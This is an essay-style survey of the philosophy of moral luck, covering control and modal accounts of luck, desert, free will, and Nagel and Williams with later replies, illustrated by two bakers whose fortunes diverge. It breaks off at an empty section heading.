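# Luck, choice and responsibility for success

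## What it means to call success luck

People disagree about how much of a person's success comes from luck and how much from their own choices and effort, and about what follows for credit, blame and reward. Moral philosophers ask whether someone can deserve praise for things that chance helped bring about. Writers on free will ask whether anyone controls their choices in the way that praise and blame seem to require. Political philosophers ask whether a just society would let people keep what they gained through luck. Economists try to measure how much income inequality comes from things nobody chooses, such as their parents.

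The argument over luck and success is also political. In 2012 Barack Obama pointed out that successful business owners had not built the schools that prepared them or the roads their goods travel on. Mitt Romney, his opponent for president, called the remark insulting, and conservative commentators heard an attack on personal responsibility. Obama's point was about what causes success, but his critics responded as if it were about who deserves credit, and both sides also had taxes in mind. The philosopher Levy (2019), in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, uses the episode to argue that much of the quarrel between left and right is about luck. He also cites evidence that countries whose citizens attribute poverty to bad luck tend to have larger welfare states, though either could cause the other.

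### Two bakers, three questions

Ana and Ben each open a bakery. They put in the same work and their shops are equally good. Then the city closes Ben's street for a year. Ana does well, but Ben's customers stop coming and he ends the year in debt.

The closure caused the whole difference between Ana's income and Ben's, since the story holds everything else equal. It does not follow that Ana's success is all luck, because without the work she would have no shop. When Ana says that she worked for her money and a critic says that she was lucky, both can be right, because she is explaining why she has an income and the critic is explaining why it is bigger than Ben's. Much popular argument about success seems to overlook this distinction.

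Being responsible for an outcome is different from causing it. Vallentyne (2010) holds in *Brute Luck and Responsibility* that a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that it suitably reflects the exercise of her agency. Someone who flicks a light switch that a stranger has secretly wired to a bomb causes the explosion, but she is not responsible for it because she could not reasonably have known. Small children also cause many outcomes without having the capacities that responsibility requires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry points out. Ana is responsible for running a good bakery, but neither she nor Ben is responsible for Ben's street.

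That still leaves open who should keep the gains and bear the losses. Perhaps the city should compensate Ben, or taxpayers (including Ana) should, or he should bear the loss himself as one of the hazards of trade. The fact that he was not responsible does not determine the answer. Vallentyne says explicitly that his notion of responsibility does not settle who owes what to whom. He notes that most moral theories hold people accountable only for what they are responsible for, but some do not.

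The gap also exists in the other direction. Knight argues in *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice* that if justice simply let the results of responsible acts stand, a thief who freely stole a wallet would be entitled to keep it, and there would be a case for returning the money only if his responsibility were in doubt. So a theory of justice must also settle what a person should gain or lose by an act. *Responsibility and the Consequences of Choice* (2009) calls this missing part the "principle of stakes". If Ben had known about the closure and opened anyway, the choice would have been his, but that wouldn't settle whether he should lose a month's takings, the shop or his house.

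### Control and chance

In most philosophical arguments about success, luck means whatever affects a person but lies outside that person's control. So the closure is bad luck for Ben, and the open street is good luck for Ana. Luck in this sense also includes things unrelated to games of chance, such as the country someone is born in, a good ear, or patient parents. The philosopher Thomas Nagel sorted such luck into four kinds, according to whether it affects how actions turn out, the situations people face, the kind of people they are, or the earlier causes of what they do.

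Ordinary speakers often mean instead that something happened but might easily not have. In *The modal account of luck*, Pritchard defends a refined version of this idea against the control account. On his view, an event is lucky if it fails to occur in a broad range of nearby possible worlds, meaning situations that share the relevant starting conditions and differ only slightly from the actual one. Winning a fair lottery is the standard example, since a very small change in how the balls fell would have prevented the win.

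Levy combines the two ideas. On his account, something is lucky for a person if it matters to her, she lacks direct control over it, and it is chancy in roughly Pritchard's sense. He argues that lack of control is not enough by comparing three reckless drivers. Frog takes a blind corner too fast and hits a cyclist. Toad drives just as badly and misses a pedestrian by inches. Newt speeds down a high street on the morning of a parade and hits someone. Newt had no more control than Frog over whether she hit anybody, yet it would be odd to call her unlucky, because hitting someone is what one should expect from driving like that past a crowd.

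This seems right about the word "luck", but it is less clear that it damages the control account as a way to think about responsibility, because control can come in degrees. Vallentyne ties a person's responsibility for an outcome to how much her choice raised its chance, and Newt raised the chance of an injury much more than Frog did.

When success is called luck, the relevant idea is control. Some children have parents who can pay for good schools, provide connections, and make sure that a missed first job leads to a nearly equivalent second one. Levy calls this "buffering" against luck. Such a child is close to certain to do well, so if luck is purely a matter of chance, the eventual success is hardly luck at all. Yet people who complain that the rich owe their position to luck have this sort of success in mind, and its near-certainty is part of their complaint. To cover such cases, Levy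 adds a category of "nonchancy" luck, for things that matter to a person, lie outside her direct control and are uncommon among the people with whom one compares her. He says that one is lucky to be well buffered. With this addition, his account and the control account mostly agree about the cases that matter here, and both treat lack of control as part of luck.

The control definition of luck is too broad, since nobody controls the sunrise but nobody calls it lucky. Robert Hartman, the philosopher who has defended the definition at greatest length, accepts this and concludes that the puzzle about moral judgement was never strictly about luck. The excess breadth does little harm in comparisons between people, because things like the sunrise are the same for both sides, such as the owners of two bakeries.

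*Luck*, Church and Hartman's introduction to a handbook on the subject, describes lack of control as the standard sense in writing on luck and moral judgement. It also summarises Daniel Statman's argument that finding out the true nature of luck would not solve the problem, and that philosophers need a theory of praise and blame instead. Likewise, the bakers Ana and Ben could agree on what "luck" means and still disagree about whether Ana may keep the difference.

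Another reason to fix the meaning of "luck" in advance is that everyday talk of luck contains a moral verdict on what the person did. In experiments reported in *The Folk Concept of Luck* (Attie-Picker 2019), participants read about a surgeon who either forgot to wash his hands or took special care, and whose operation then failed or succeeded. The outcome had a probability of about 30 per cent in every version, but participants were more willing to call it luck when a careless surgeon succeeded or a careful one failed. In another study, a university president let a controversial speaker give a talk, with good results. Participants attributed these results to luck if they disagreed with the decision, but not if they thought it was right. Someone who dislikes how Ana makes her money will probably find it easier to call her lucky, and will mistake this for an observation about causes.

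### Thin and thick luck

Political philosophers use the word in a more minimal sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* entry, calling something a matter of "thin" luck for a person most commonly means only that she is not morally responsible for it. "Thick" luck adds an account of why she is not, for example that she did not control the outcome, or that it did not result, in the appropriate way, from a choice she made.

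The two thick accounts usually count the same outcomes as luck, but not always. Suppose Ben decides to close his shop for a day, unaware that a power cut would have closed it anyway. The closure results from his choice, but he had no control over whether the shop would close. Or suppose he cannot decide whether to renew his insurance, and the deadline passes. He had control over whether the policy lapsed, but he never chose to let it lapse.

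It also matters which fact one is calling luck. Philosophers discuss a driver who deliberately develops a taste for long leisure drives while petrol is cheap, then faces a steep, unforeseeable price rise. Being worse off because of her taste may well be bad luck, even though the taste itself is not. Similarly, Ben chose his street but not its closure, so "he chose to be there" answers only part of the question.

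Vallentyne, following Susan Hurley, thinks that people who want justice to offset luck should use the thin notion of luck and let the best theory of responsibility determine what counts as luck. They can then agree on the aim while still arguing about what makes anyone responsible. But thin luck can't explain why someone isn't responsible. "Ben is not responsible, because it was luck" just means "Ben is not responsible, because he is not responsible." Anyone who wants to move from "it was luck" to "so you can take no credit" needs a thick notion, and has to defend it.

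Defining luck as lack of control is also not enough to show that Ben is not responsible for what followed the closure. The definition makes the closure luck for him, but the conclusion also requires the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) entry lists many everyday judgements that conflict with this principle, even though it sounds obvious. For example, people blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose intended victim happened to trip as the bullet arrived.

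### Responsibility and desert

Someone deserves something when it would be fitting for them to receive it, given what they are or have done. A claim of desert has three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* entry calls the deserver, the desert (the thing deserved) and the desert base (the feature that makes it fitting). For example, a student deserves a high grade because her work was excellent. Entitlement is different because it depends on rules actually in force. If a grandfather leaves his fortune to a rich and cruel grandchild who never showed him respect, the grandchild is legally entitled to the money but may not deserve any of it.

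Deserving something is also different from being responsible for it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades is responsible for his own death, which is why people admire him, but he does not deserve to die. A poor saint who stumbles on a gold nugget is not responsible for finding it, yet he may well deserve to be richer. So Ana may deserve her good year even if she was not responsible for it, contrary to a common argument.

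A saint who happens upon gold did nothing to find it, but he is presumably responsible for his goodness, which is the reason he deserves the gold. Several philosophers, including John Rawls, have held that a person can deserve something only on the basis of a feature she is responsible for. The usual counterexamples are people poisoned by a restaurant, who deserve compensation, and a sick child, who deserves its parents' care, though none of them is responsible for being in that condition. These examples are convincing for compensation and sympathy, but it is much less obvious that they apply to rewards, which are what arguments about success are mostly about.

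Whether Ana deserves more than Ben depends largely on the desert base. If people deserve income for effort, the two bakers deserve the same, and something is wrong when she ends up with more. That alone does not show whether she has too much or he has too little. If people deserve income for what they contribute, she deserves more because she sold more bread, even though she sold more because the city dug up a different street.

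### Four positions on free will

Some philosophers think determinism raises a deeper problem than where people grow up. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every choice, so that only one future is ever possible. Social determinism is a different claim, that upbringing and social position fix, or very largely shape, what people do and become. Determinism could be true even if upbringing mattered little.

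The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) entry describes two ways determinism might remove control. People might be unable to do anything other than what they do, or they might not be the ultimate source of their actions. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Many point out that a person whose choice has causes can still act for her own reasons, without being forced. Libertarians about free will, a view unrelated to political libertarianism, hold that people are free and that their freedom requires choices that earlier events do not determine.

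Responsibility skepticism is the view that no one ever deserves praise or blame in the "basic" sense, a qualification introduced by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. Someone deserves praise or blame in this sense only because of what she did, understanding its moral status, and not because of any good that praising or blaming her would do. Most skeptics today do not rely on determinism being true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), they argue that random events in the causes of a decision would give people no more control than determined ones. They also do not want to abolish every practice of holding people to account. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom keep the forward-looking parts, such as repairing relationships and helping wrongdoers become better people.

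How much of Ana's success counts as luck depends heavily on which of these views is right. If no one is responsible for anything, then in the thin sense everything is luck, her early mornings as much as the open street. A compatibilist can say that Ana is responsible for her early mornings, because she got up for what she saw as good reason, but not for the open street. A compatibilist can also think that Ana and Ben both chose freely and still hold that choice justifies very little of the gap between rich and poor. People who are fully responsible for their choices may have had very different options.

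## Nagel and Williams on moral luck

The modern debate over whether luck can affect what people deserve praise or blame for began in 1976 with two papers, both called *Moral Luck*. One was by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, and the other was a reply by Thomas Nagel, who revised it in 1979. Williams invented the phrase and later said he had expected it to sound like a contradiction in terms, since most people would say that nobody earns moral credit or blame for something that was just luck.

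### The control principle

Philosophers now call this assumption the control principle: people are open to moral judgement only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control. A corollary is that we should not judge two people differently if they differ only in ways that neither controlled.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the principle's appeal with a woman who steps hard on your toes. You stop blaming her when you learn that someone pushed her, although your toes hurt as much as before. It gives a similar example for the corollary. Two drivers take every precaution, but a dog runs out in front of one of them and is killed. Few people would think worse of that driver than of the other.

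Nagel connects these reactions to what blame is. Someone who blames a man for an act is judging him, not just saying it is bad that the act happened or that he exists. If she finds out that he acted by accident, under physical force or in ignorance of the facts, she can still think the event was terrible, but her judgement of him loses its basis. Immanuel Kant took the idea to its limit, holding that a good will would "sparkle like a jewel" even if bad luck kept it from achieving anything.

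What people do depends on things outside their control in many more ways than the familiar excuses cover, yet we still judge them. If these judgements are correct, there is moral luck and the control principle is false.

### Four kinds of luck

Nagel describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If nothing runs into the road, he will blame himself only slightly for the lapse. If a child runs out and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for a death. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs out. This is resultant luck, or luck in how actions turn out. The law often makes a similar distinction, punishing attempted murder less severely than murder.

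People can work out these harsher verdicts in advance, so the verdicts are not just reactions to the shock of a death. Someone who has left the bath running with a baby in it knows, while running up the stairs, that she has either done something awful or merely been careless, depending on what she is about to find. The result can even turn blame into praise. The Decembrists, who led Russian troops in a revolt against the tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had overthrown him. Because they failed, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishments that their soldiers suffered.

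An obvious way to save the control principle is to judge people only by their intentions. The careless drivers are then equally blameworthy, as are the murderer and the would-be murderer. Adam Smith recommended this rule in the eighteenth century but admitted that hardly anyone's feelings follow it.

Intentions, however, depend on the situations that people face, and this is circumstantial luck. Nagel imagines an officer in a concentration camp who might have lived peacefully and hurt nobody if the Nazis had not risen to power. He also imagines a man who lives such a life in Argentina but might have become a camp officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930. Judging the two men by their intentions leaves a vast moral difference between them, because the emigrant has no wicked ones, yet neither man controlled the circumstances that produced this difference. In another standard case,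 which Khoury retells in a handbook chapter also called *Moral Luck*, two judges are equally ready to take a bribe but only one receives an offer.

To treat the two judges alike, we would have to set aside their intentions as well and judge their characters. But people do not choose their characters either, at least not entirely. This is constitutive luck, and Nagel's examples are envy and conceit. An envious man may warmly congratulate a successful friend and never do anything to spoil his success, and a conceited man may keep his sense of superiority to himself. We think worse of both, though neither can help his feelings. Kant's answer was that moral worth lies in choosing rightly, which anyone can do whatever their temperament, so it makes no sense to condemn the temperament. Nagel allows that this may persuade us for a while, but says the condemnation returns "as soon as the argument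 is over".

Only the choice itself remains, and it has causes too. If a person isn't responsible for the results of her acts, her situation or her temperament, because she did not control them, it is hard to see how she can be responsible for a choice that resulted from earlier events she did not control. Nagel's fourth kind of luck, causal luck, is the old problem of free will. As Khoury reads him, his argument does not need determinism, since a choice with partly random causes would still arise from things the person did not do. Some philosophers regard the category as redundant because earlier causes affect a choice only through the person's character and circumstances. Even if they are right, luck would still affect the choice through that character and those circumstances.

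Nagel concludes that when we apply the control principle consistently, the area of genuine agency seems to shrink to "an extensionless point".

### Why Nagel keeps the principle

When an argument concludes that nobody deserves praise or blame for anything, we naturally suspect one of its premises. Perhaps the control principle is a hasty generalisation from easy cases like the pushed woman, and the careless driver and the camp officer are counterexamples. We could then look for a narrower principle, on which being pushed excuses people but an unlucky upbringing does not.

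Nagel thinks this account is wrong about how the principle persuades us. If the principle were only a generalisation, applying it to a new case would feel like drawing an absurd consequence from a bad theory. But when someone points out that the two drivers were equally careless and only one had a child in his path, we start to feel uneasy about blaming that driver so much more, because the lack of control seems to matter in the new case itself.

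Nagel compares his argument about control with skepticism about knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a true belief, but most people would say that she doesn't know the time, because she was right by luck. Yet all our beliefs have causes that we do not control. We can check our beliefs, but the results are further beliefs with uncontrolled causes of their own, so every true belief begins to look lucky. The skeptic reaches this conclusion by applying the ordinary standard for knowledge consistently, not by inventing an unreasonably strict one, and Nagel thinks he has done the same with the ordinary standard of control.

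One could still reply that we blame a murderer for what he is and did, however he became that sort of person. Nagel objects that this does not explain why the doubts about responsibility were ever compelling. His own explanation is that we see ourselves from the inside, as people who do things, and extend this view to others when we judge them. From the outside, a person's actions are events like any others. The more we learn about what produced them, the harder it is to keep the inside view, yet we cannot give it up. Nagel does not claim to reconcile the two views, and believes that in a sense the problem has no solution.

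Much of this depends on whether lack of control troubles people at every step, which seems far more plausible for the drivers than for character. Khoury points out that many people who hold the two drivers equally responsible are much less inclined to say the same of a compassionate schoolteacher and a sadistic murderer, though luck shaped the temperament of both. He also imagines a student who judges the drivers equally blameworthy because they have the same careless character, not because neither controlled what the child did. This student shares Nagel's reaction to the drivers but not his principle, so he need not go on to discount luck in character. He still has to explain why luck in character is different, since nobody fully controls that either.

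### Williams's painter and lorry driver

Williams was more interested in why it matters so much to us that morality should be free of luck than in how much blame people deserve. His answer is that the idea consoles us. Talent, health and good parents are unfairly spread, but on Kant's view every rational person has the same capacity for moral worth. This consoles us only if moral worth matters more than everything else, because if it were just one good among many, it would be a poor substitute for the others.

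Williams therefore looks for something of great importance that does depend on luck. He imagines a man called Gauguin, loosely based on the historical painter, who cares about his family and knows they will suffer if he leaves, but leaves anyway to become a painter. Gauguin cannot know whether he has the gift. According to Williams, only success could justify his choice.

Williams argues that no rule could have told Gauguin in advance whether he was justified in leaving his family to paint. A rule that great artists may leave their families is useless to someone who can't yet tell whether he is one. A rule for those who are reasonably convinced of their greatness is no better, because it is unclear what would make that conviction reasonable. Williams asks whether Gauguin should consult professors of art. Even if Gauguin succeeds, he gains no right to have his family accept what he did.

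How Gauguin fails also matters. If an injury on the voyage to Tahiti ends his painting, his family will have suffered for nothing, but he will never learn whether he was wrong to go. Williams calls this extrinsic failure. If he paints for years and turns out to have no real gift, the failure is intrinsic and his choice is positively unjustified. If he succeeds, painting becomes central to his life, and when he looks back from within that life he cannot wish, all things considered, that he had stayed at home. After an intrinsic failure, he has no such life to look back from and can only regret his choice.

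Nagel objected that this shows only that a painter's deepest feelings about his life need not be moral ones. If the justification were moral, it should be possible to state it beforehand, as with the baby in the bath: "if I become a great painter, leaving will have been right, and if not, it will have been unforgivable". Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, tries six readings of the justification that Williams had in mind. On the best of them, success transforms the painter's outlook, so that he no longer regrets his choice on the whole. But Lang also imagines a painter who achieves very little, is disappointed, and later comes to feel that the attempt was worthwhile anyway. He no longer regrets his choice either, so he seems to be justified without the achievement that was supposed to justify him. This is a serious difficulty, because people can stop regretting things that they should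 regret.

Williams's other well-known example is easier to accept. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab would be horrified, but the driver will feel something different, because he did it. Williams calls this agent-regret. The driver may want to make amends, and hearing that an insurer has paid the family may not settle his mind. Other people will rightly try to comfort him, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted the comfort too readily. For Williams, the case shows that a person's sense of who he is includes things he did without meaning to. It does not show that the driver is to blame, so someone who believes in the control principle can accept everything in it.

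Many readers took Williams to be arguing that moral luck exists. In a 1993 postscript to the paper, he distinguished ethics from morality. "Ethics" is the wider term and covers the general question of how to live. "Morality" is one local system of ideas that especially emphasizes obligation and resisting luck. Part of its point is "to provide a shelter against luck". Morality in this narrow sense can keep the control principle, and there is then no moral luck. But it is no longer supreme, since the painter's case is meant to show that something outside it can matter as much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a dilemma in which moral value is either sometimes a matter of luck or not the highest kind of value. Queloz (2022), in *A Shelter from Luck*, notes that Williams had already called the "morality system" a "deeply rooted and still powerful misconception of life".

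There are at least two ways to resist this argument. One can deny that the painter is justified in any sense, in which case his case doesn't show that anything rivals moral value. Or one can say, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that morality may be well worth having even if it is not supreme. Luck does seem to play a more obvious part in the wider question of how to live. Aristotle thought that becoming virtuous requires the right upbringing, and that acting generously requires having something to give.

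### Credit for the two bakers

Most cases in this debate are about blame, but Nagel means his argument to cover credit too. Ana and Ben, the two bakers, did the same work, and the city closed only Ben's street. That is resultant luck, so by the corollary Ana deserves no more moral credit than Ben.

Carla is as able and hard-working as they are and would have run an equally good shop, but she never found a bank willing to lend to her. She has had bad circumstantial luck, and people who admire Ana for her bakery will find nothing comparable to admire in Carla. *Moral praise and moral performance* (Lillehammer 2025) gives a smaller example of the same thing. A guest in a white suit stumbles towards a jug of sangria, and a bystander steps in, saves the suit and is warmly thanked. If the guest had regained his balance unaided, the bystander would have been just as ready to help but could have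 expected a nod at most.

Ana is also patient, has a good palate and doesn't mind getting up at four in the morning. Much of that is constitutive luck. Finally, her decision to open a bakery had causes that go back to before she was born. If we subtract everything she did not control, nothing is left to praise her for. We can still be glad that the bakery exists, as we are glad of a good harvest.

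Much praise isn't moral, though. A prize for the best loaf should go to the best loaf, whatever its baker's advantages. Nagel remarks that nobody wins a Nobel Prize for brilliant reasoning that turns out to be wrong, and few people find this paradoxical. So the argument doesn't challenge the claims that Ana is a good baker and runs a thriving business, but it does challenge the further claim, which people seem to make easily, that her success makes her more admirable as a person than Ben or Carla.

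Lillehammer thinks that even moral praise can properly depend on luck. He describes someone who, without great effort, treats job applicants with unfamiliar names fairly. She may look back on this with pride if discrimination is rife in her profession, but the same conduct is hardly worth mentioning if everyone around her already disapproves of discrimination. He proposes that lack of control should moderate praise without always ruling it out, though he admits that his loosest version of the control principle may have little force. He also worries that the strict version can suggest that moral excellence is always within a person's reach. A community that believes this may not notice that it has prevented some people from achieving it, or that it owes them help.

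In Williams's terms, the closure of Ben's bakery was an extrinsic failure, so it gives him no reason to think that he was wrong to open it. If customers had tried his bread and disliked it, he would have had to reconsider. But if he had persuaded an assistant to leave a secure job for his shop, and she had lost her new job when the customers stopped coming, he would not be to blame, yet it would be strange if he felt no more about it than a neighbour who had heard the news.

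## Whether chance results change what a person deserves

If they accept Nagel's argument, people who still want to praise and blame can either keep the control principle and try to judge others only by what luck has not affected, or accept that luck sometimes changes what a person deserves. A popular compromise holds that luck in circumstances and character can affect how much praise or blame a person deserves, but luck in results never does. Hartman calls this the Asymmetry View in *Accepting Moral Luck*.

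Suppose two people drive home equally drunk and one of them kills a pedestrian. Someone who thinks the two deserve the same blame has to explain why people seem to blame the killer more. If she accepts the compromise, she also has to explain why luck in results doesn't affect what people deserve when every other kind of luck does.

### Results as evidence

One explanation is that we use the result as a clue to how firmly someone was committed to a plan, which we rarely know. If a man shoots at his enemy and kills him, that is some evidence that he meant to go through with it, whereas a miss leaves room for doubt. On this account, we would stop judging two gunmen differently if we knew that their intentions and resolve were the same.

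The philosopher Norvin Richards extends the idea to circumstances. Nagel's emigrant, who left for Argentina and never became a camp officer, deserves to be judged by what he would have done in Germany. We may not be entitled to treat him as harshly as the officer, but only because we cannot know what he would have done. The idea is hard to extend to luck in character, because there we condemn the trait itself.

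Susan Wolf offers another explanation. She describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for what one's actions cause, even beyond what justice demands. We expect the driver who killed someone to show this virtue, and would think badly of her if she shrugged. We can easily mistake that expectation for a judgment that she is more to blame. Darren Domsky objects that we do think she is more to blame, rather than merely wanting her to blame herself more. Another possible explanation is that the law punishes murder more than attempted murder for practical reasons, and people mistake this legal difference for a moral one.

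Hartman points out that explanations like these carry little weight without an independent reason to think the ordinary reaction is wrong. Several philosophers have tried to give one.

### Responsible for more, but not more to blame

Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of someone's responsibility, which is the range of things she is responsible for, from its degree, which is how much praise or blame she deserves. He argues that luck can affect scope but never degree. The driver who kills is responsible for a death and the other driver is not, but they are equally blameworthy. Zimmerman can therefore agree with much of what people say about the driver who kills.

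He then applies the same rule to every other kind of luck. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, shows how far this goes by adding three people to the two drunk drivers. The first gets drunk and climbs into her car, but it will not start, so she takes a taxi. The second would have gone to the party and driven home drunk, but her employer called her in to work that evening. The third never drives drunk because a drunk driver killed her father when she was a child, but she would have driven drunk if her childhood had been different. On Zimmerman's view, all five deserve the same blame. The woman called in to work did nothing wrong that evening, so the scope of her responsibility is zero, but she is still blameworthy because of what she would freely have done.

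Zimmerman allows one exception. Some traits may be essential to a person, meaning she could not have existed without them. It would then make no sense to ask what she would have done without them, so luck in having them may remain.

Many people will find the case of the woman at work hard to accept. One objection is that nobody can be blameworthy without being blameworthy for something. Another is that there may be no fact about what a person would freely have done in a situation that never arose. Nathan Hanna adds the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful, isolated utopia and never developed the traits that would lead her to resist tyranny. She would collaborate if she lived under a regime like the Nazis'. Hanna thinks she is clearly less culpable than someone who did collaborate.

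Hartman's own objection is based on the purpose of blame. Blaming someone means, at least in part, protesting against an attitude that his conduct expressed and inviting him to regret it. In one example, Charles has never gambled recklessly and thinks it is wrong to gamble away one's savings. If he lost his job, he would be so distraught that he would bet everything the family has. He keeps his job, but an angel tells his wife what he would have done, and she blames him for it. Charles would be bewildered. He has made no such bet, does not intend to and thinks it would be wrong, so she has nothing to protest against. Hartman takes this as evidence that Charles is not blameworthy, but grants that a person can sometimes be blameworthy even if nobody may properly blame him.

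These objections are strong, but they apply to the extension to merely possible acts. The two drivers both actually drove drunk, so a person can use the distinction between scope and degree for them without following Zimmerman any further. That is the Asymmetry View again, and anyone who holds it needs a separate reason for stopping there.

### The coach and the assassins

David Enoch compares moral assessment with how we judge whether a decision is rational. A basketball coach has to decide who will take the last shot of a tied game. If she picks the player with the best chance and he misses, she still made a good decision, because we assess her rationality by how she used the information she had when she chose. Luck in results therefore doesn't affect at least one familiar kind of assessment, and it may not affect moral assessment either.

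To show that it actually is, Enoch asks what we want from such judgements. He thinks we want to predict how people will behave, and that how well someone played her hand is a better guide to that than whether she won. This step is weaker than the first, because people often predict from past results, sensibly or not, and blame probably has other purposes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the comparison with the coach is strong enough without this step, and that anyone who treats the two kinds of assessment differently should say why. Williams would have challenged the comparison, because he thought success could give his painter a rational justification for leaving home.

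According to *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, the legal theorist Simester takes a similar view of criminal law. He argues that how blameworthy a defendant is depends only on how badly the defendant responded to reasons in acting, and is therefore fixed once the defendant has acted. His argument does not rely on the defendant's lack of control over the outcome. On his view, a death may change the name of the crime but does not justify a heavier sentence.

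Matt Talbert (2024) argues from puzzles about causation. In one case, two assassins each fire a shot that would have killed the victim on its own. In another, the victim is hardier, and it takes both shots to kill him. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributes more to the death in the first case, because each fires with enough energy to kill. If it means making a difference, each contributes more in the second, because the victim would have survived if either had not fired. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, thinks that how responsible a person is for an outcome depends on how much they contributed to causing it. On this view there is a further kind of moral luck, since neither assassin controls what the other does.

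Talbert replies that we do not need a theory of causation to know how much blame the assassins deserve. Someone who changed her mind about causation would have no reason to think better or worse of them. If so, the size of a person's causal contribution does not affect how blameworthy he is. An outcome could affect his blameworthiness only through his causal connection to it, so the outcome does not affect his blameworthiness either.

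This seems persuasive about degrees of causing. A defender of moral luck could reply that an assassin deserves more blame if he is a cause of a death, regardless of how much he contributed to it. But on the simplest difference-making theory, neither assassin in the first case is a cause, because the victim would have died even if only the other had fired. The defender would then need a theory of causation after all, or would have to insist that both men are obviously causes, whatever the theory implies.

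### Swenson's river walk

Some people accept that luck in circumstances affects what we deserve but think this is unfair. Philip Swenson tries to remove the unfairness. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Alice and Claire each walk along a river. Alice sees a drowning child and rescues him. Claire meets nobody, though she would probably have rescued a child if she had seen one drowning. Alice seems to have had a chance to earn praise that Claire never got.

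Swenson's answer is that Alice also ran a risk. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that she would rescue the child. Rescuing him earns her 10 units of desert. Leaving him to drown, which had a 10 per cent chance, would have cost her 90. Before she chose, her expected desert was therefore

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 9 − 9 = 0.

Claire, who faces no choice, also has an expected desert of 0. The walk put neither of them ahead. Alice ends up at +10 because of her own free choice.

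Swenson, in *Moral Luck, Free Will Theodicies, and Theological Determinism*, gives everyone this starting point of 0, whatever their temperament. Abe has a bad character through no fault of his own, and when someone offers him $10,000 to commit a murder he is 50 per cent likely to do it. He would earn 25 by resisting and lose 25 by killing. Chase is naturally virtuous and 90 per cent likely to refuse, so he would earn only 10 by refusing and lose 90 by killing. In general, the credit for doing the right thing, multiplied by the chance p of doing it, must equal the discredit for failing, multiplied by (1 − p). A person with only a 10 per cent chance of acting well would therefore earn nine times as much by succeeding as she would lose by failing.

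Plausibly, doing right deserves more credit when it is hard, and failing deserves more blame when doing right would have been easy. The claim that credit and blame should balance exactly is much stronger, and the main reason to believe it seems to be that it would make morality fair. If they did balance exactly, no one could earn credit without risking blame. Swenson accepts a surprising consequence, that a God who could not do wrong would not be praiseworthy.

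The proposal also requires real chances. If Alice was certain to tell a lie that lowers her desert by 5, her expected desert was −5 and she started at a disadvantage. Swenson concludes that the proposal will not satisfy people who think our choices are both determined and free. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless raise another difficulty. Someone can be blameworthy without exercising her agency in any direction, as when a walker fails to notice the child because she is not paying attention. The only difference between her and Claire is then that there was a child to notice.

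Swenson's scheme is meant for circumstances and character. It doesn't help with the two drunk drivers, who made the same choice with the same chances and differ only in what happened afterwards.

### Guilt, attitudes and dependability

Philosophers who accept moral luck often begin with the reactions that its opponents explain away. Michael Moore notes that we resent people who succeed in harming us more than people who fail, and feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves. We also treat consequences as bearing on how good or bad a choice is when we are deciding what to do. He argues that the best explanation of all this is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

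Moore also thinks that Nagel misuses "luck" and "control". Suppose a gunman kills his target, and another fires in the same way but a freak gust deflects his bullet. Nobody would ordinarily say that the first gunman killed by luck, or that he lacked control because he did not control the wind. Moore thinks that morality is immune to flukes, and that we mistake this for the much stronger claim that it is immune to everything outside our control. This may well explain why the control principle seems so obvious. But neither of the two drunk drivers' results need be a fluke, so it doesn't explain why people hesitate over that case.

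Robert Adams notes that we blame people for racist contempt even if we do not think they can control it. He thinks a person can be blamed for an attitude if it is their own response to others and they have enough information to appreciate what is wrong with it. An opponent can say that contempt makes someone a bad person, but that he deserves blame only for acting on it or failing to resist it. Even if Adams is right, his cases concern luck in character. They undermine the control principle as a universal rule, but they do not show that the drivers' different results change what they deserve.

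Margaret Urban Walker argues that a world governed by the control principle would be worse than ours, because people who took responsibility only for what they controlled could not be relied on for the care and repair that everyone sometimes needs. A friend's illness is outside my control, for example, but if I am dependable I accept that I have to help. The illness gives me a duty, though, and I deserve blame only for neglecting that duty, which I do control. So people who reject moral luck can agree that chance often decides what our duties are.

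Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, offers a more systematic case. He follows Robert Nozick and David Brink in treating deserved blame as the product of two things:

deserved blame = wrongfulness × responsibility.

Responsibility runs from 0, for someone with a full excuse, to 1. An adolescent deserves less blame than an adult who commits the same crime because the adolescent is less responsible. A petty thief deserves less blame than a murderer, even if both were in full control, because petty theft is a less serious wrong. Now suppose two women shoot at the same victim with the same intention. One kills the victim, but a falling chandelier stops the other's bullet. Both women are fully responsible for what they did. If killing is a worse wrong than trying to kill, the first woman deserves more blame, even if she had no more control than the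 second.

The formula moves the argument from control to wrongfulness, where the control principle has less obvious force, and is not meant for exact calculation. An opponent has to say either that killing is no more wrong than attempting to kill, or that the extra wrongfulness adds no blame. The first answer is not absurd, since many people would say that the two women did equally wrong. Michael Otsuka reaches a conclusion like Tiffany's by comparing reckless people with gamblers, who take on the bad results of a risk when they choose to run it.

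### Three would-be killers

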